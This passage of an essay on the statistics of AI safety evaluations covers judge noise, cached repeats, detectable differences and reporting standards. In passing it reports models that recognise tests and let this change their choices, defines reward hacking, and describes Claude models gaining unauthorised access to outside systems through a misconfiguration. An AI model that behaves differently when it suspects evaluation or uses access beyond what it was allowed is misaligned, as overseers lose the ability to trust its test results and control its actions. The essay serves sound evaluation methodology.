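A language model coded the papers and had to quote its evidence. A person also coded 30 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two disagreed on only one paper about whether the evaluation was repeated, which put the share of repeated evaluations at 16.7% or 20.0%. The true share may be lower, because the coding also counted evaluations as repeated if they ran each comparison twice only to swap the order of the answers. The coding of uncertainty was less consistent, so Anand reports a range of 46% to 67%.

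Anand also compared the improvements that papers claim with the smallest differences their benchmarks can detect. Seventeen of the claimed improvements were on MT-Bench, where the median was equivalent to about 0.3 points on its 1–10 scale. All 17 were below the minimum detectable difference, which is about 1 point with one judge and all 80 questions. Of 53 improvements in win rate, 37 were too small to detect with one judge.

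These claims may still be true. The minimum detectable difference allows for a change of judge, so a team that reused the original judge would be more likely to get the same result. This threshold also comes from Anand's own systems, judges and scoring instructions, which matters most for the win rates because many of the papers reporting them used other tests.

Papers that named the judge and the number of items were more likely than the others to report an improvement above the MT-Bench threshold (14 of 35, or 40%, against 6 of 25, or 24%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak support for Anand's conclusion that good disclosure tends to accompany results that hold up.

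### Repeats that were only copies

A test can also look far more repeatable than it is. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first stored copies of earlier answers. The gateway that passed on the requests saved each answer and returned it whenever it received an identical request, so the estimated noise between repeats was zero.

Anand noticed because the study recorded each response's identifier. Comparing the text would not have been enough, since a consistent judge often gives the same short score twice. For long replies sampled at temperature 1, however, identical text is a strong warning sign.

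A gateway that caches model replies could make every repeat of a simulated conversation identical. The attacker's first request is the same in every repeat of a scenario, so the gateway would return the same stored opening message. The target would then receive the same input, so its reply would also come from the cache, and so on to the last turn. If a developer ran each scenario five times, the five repeats would be copies of one conversation. The intraclass correlation would be 1, and the developer would conclude that repeats are pointless and run each scenario once in future. Another laboratory without the cache would then get different verdicts from the same scenarios.

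Two other problems Anand reported could also affect safety tests. Some judges that reason before answering used up their token limit and returned nothing, which removed them from the panel without any error. In one part of the study, the losses included a whole judge and 12 of 50 items. The gateway also returned whatever model name it had received, so its reply did not confirm which version had answered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that testers can detect when a different model is answering behind an API by applying item response theory to its pattern of responses to safety questions.

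### What developers publish

Developers' largest tests are much bigger than most academic ones. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 conversations with each model, using about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model investigated the target and another scored it on roughly 30 dimensions.

With the running example's variances, that design would give a standard error of 0.8 points for the gap between two models, compared with 1.91 for the invented test, and could detect a 2.2-point gap with 80% power. But if a judge's bias towards particular models has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error for a claim about judges in general would be 2.3 points. At this scale, adding another judge would reduce that error much more than adding another thousand scenarios.

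The audit is also only part of the evidence. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has separate sections on reports from pilot users, automated monitoring, tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and testing by outside groups. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than a small gap in one average.

Some published comparisons concern very low rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports one kind of misbehaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. Distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from a rate of 0.02% with 80% power takes about 235,000 completions per model. Monitoring can supply that many, but users may give the two models different work, so equal rates would not show that the models are equally safe on the same tasks.

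Readers can also misjudge what a published percentage means. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal states suggested that it recognised a test and let this influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) reports that the share was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The difference between 43% and 36% would be significant with about 370 independent transcripts per model, but the difference between 36% and 35% would require about 17,600 per model.

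In a post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The larger that change, the more it can distort a comparison. Suppose two models both cause harm in 12% of conversations when they don't suspect a test and in 4% when they do. If one suspects a test 35% of the time and the other 43%, their measured harm rates will be 9.2% and 8.6%. The second would look slightly safer in every rerun, although the two would behave identically with real users who raised no suspicion.

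Anthropic states in its November 2026 guidance that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to the guidance, these tests help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what its next safety training should cover. A gap between two models that does not repeat can therefore affect these decisions as well as the system card.

Batalis (2026) treats safety tests as scientific experiments in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an essay published with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For each test, she asks what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. A drug that slows the growth of two lines of cancer cells may not work on other lines, or in a living patient. Similarly, the developer in the invented example measured how often one judge flagged conversations between one attacker and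 each model on 100 scenarios, which is much narrower than the claim that "B is safer". Batalis stresses that a sound experiment can still fail to support the broader claim, so criticising the claim is not the same as criticising the test.

OpenAI's guidance for third-party evaluations makes a similar distinction. To claim that one system outperforms another in a controlled comparison, a tester needs to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. A tester who has optimised the set-up separately for each system should disclose this in the report. These conditions are necessary for a fair safety comparison but not sufficient, because the same judge can make different errors on different models.

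### When one transcript is enough

Red teaming often aims to find out whether a model can fail in a particular way, not how often it does. A single verified transcript is enough to show that it can, without a standard error. A failed attempt to reproduce the result is weak evidence against it, because a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns. Someone who doubts the finding should examine the original transcript first.

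Verification requires a person to confirm that the behaviour is harmful and that the target model produced it. In Anthropic's audit, the investigator can write the beginning of the target's replies, so some of the words attributed to the target may not be its own.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four verified cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in one of several transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

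Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would not give a useful harm rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card, citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

One transcript is enough to prove that a failure happened, but testers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. So if they verify a failure in model A and find none in model B, that does not show that B is safer unless they searched equally hard in both.

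### Gaps that are large enough to survive

Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Small tests let researchers without much computing power try out ideas quickly, and they can be enough when an effect is large. For example, ten requests per model can distinguish a model that fails nine times from one that fails once (p = 0.001). They also point out that image generation improved rapidly while researchers were criticising its standard measures, so a field can progress despite flawed measurements.

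Rankings of very different models also often stay the same when the judge changes. Four of the five judges in the therapy study put the models in the same order, even though the scores they gave differed widely. The order of close competitors is much less stable. On Anand's benchmarks, a single judge put two neighbouring systems from the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. Readers can therefore put some trust in the difference between the top and bottom of a league table, but very little in the difference between first and second place.

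### What a report has to disclose

Several organisations have published reporting standards. *STREAM* (2025), developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, includes a three-page template for developers but initially covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. The guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies, is for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST guidance. Canada's ISED advises evaluators to share enough information for others to understand, trust and use the results in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members of the same network.

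For a comparison based on simulated conversations, that means at least:

- the exact claim, including the definition of harm, whether it extends beyond these scenarios, this attacker and this judge, and how many other comparisons the developer made
- the dated version, provider, instructions and temperature of all three models, the turn limit, any use of rewinding, and the dates of the test
- the scenarios and how the developer chose them, or a description and a few examples if publishing them all would be dangerous
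- the number of scenarios and repeats, and how many conversations failed, with an explanation of how the developer counted them
- the judge's error rates on each target, measured against human labels
- the gap with its paired standard error, and the results for each scenario, attacker and judge, which can carry code numbers if the scenarios are secret
- how often each model refused harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect harm rate (Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also asks for both measures)
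- the stored transcripts with their response identifiers, at least for independent reviewers, so that someone else can rescore them and check that the repeats were not copies
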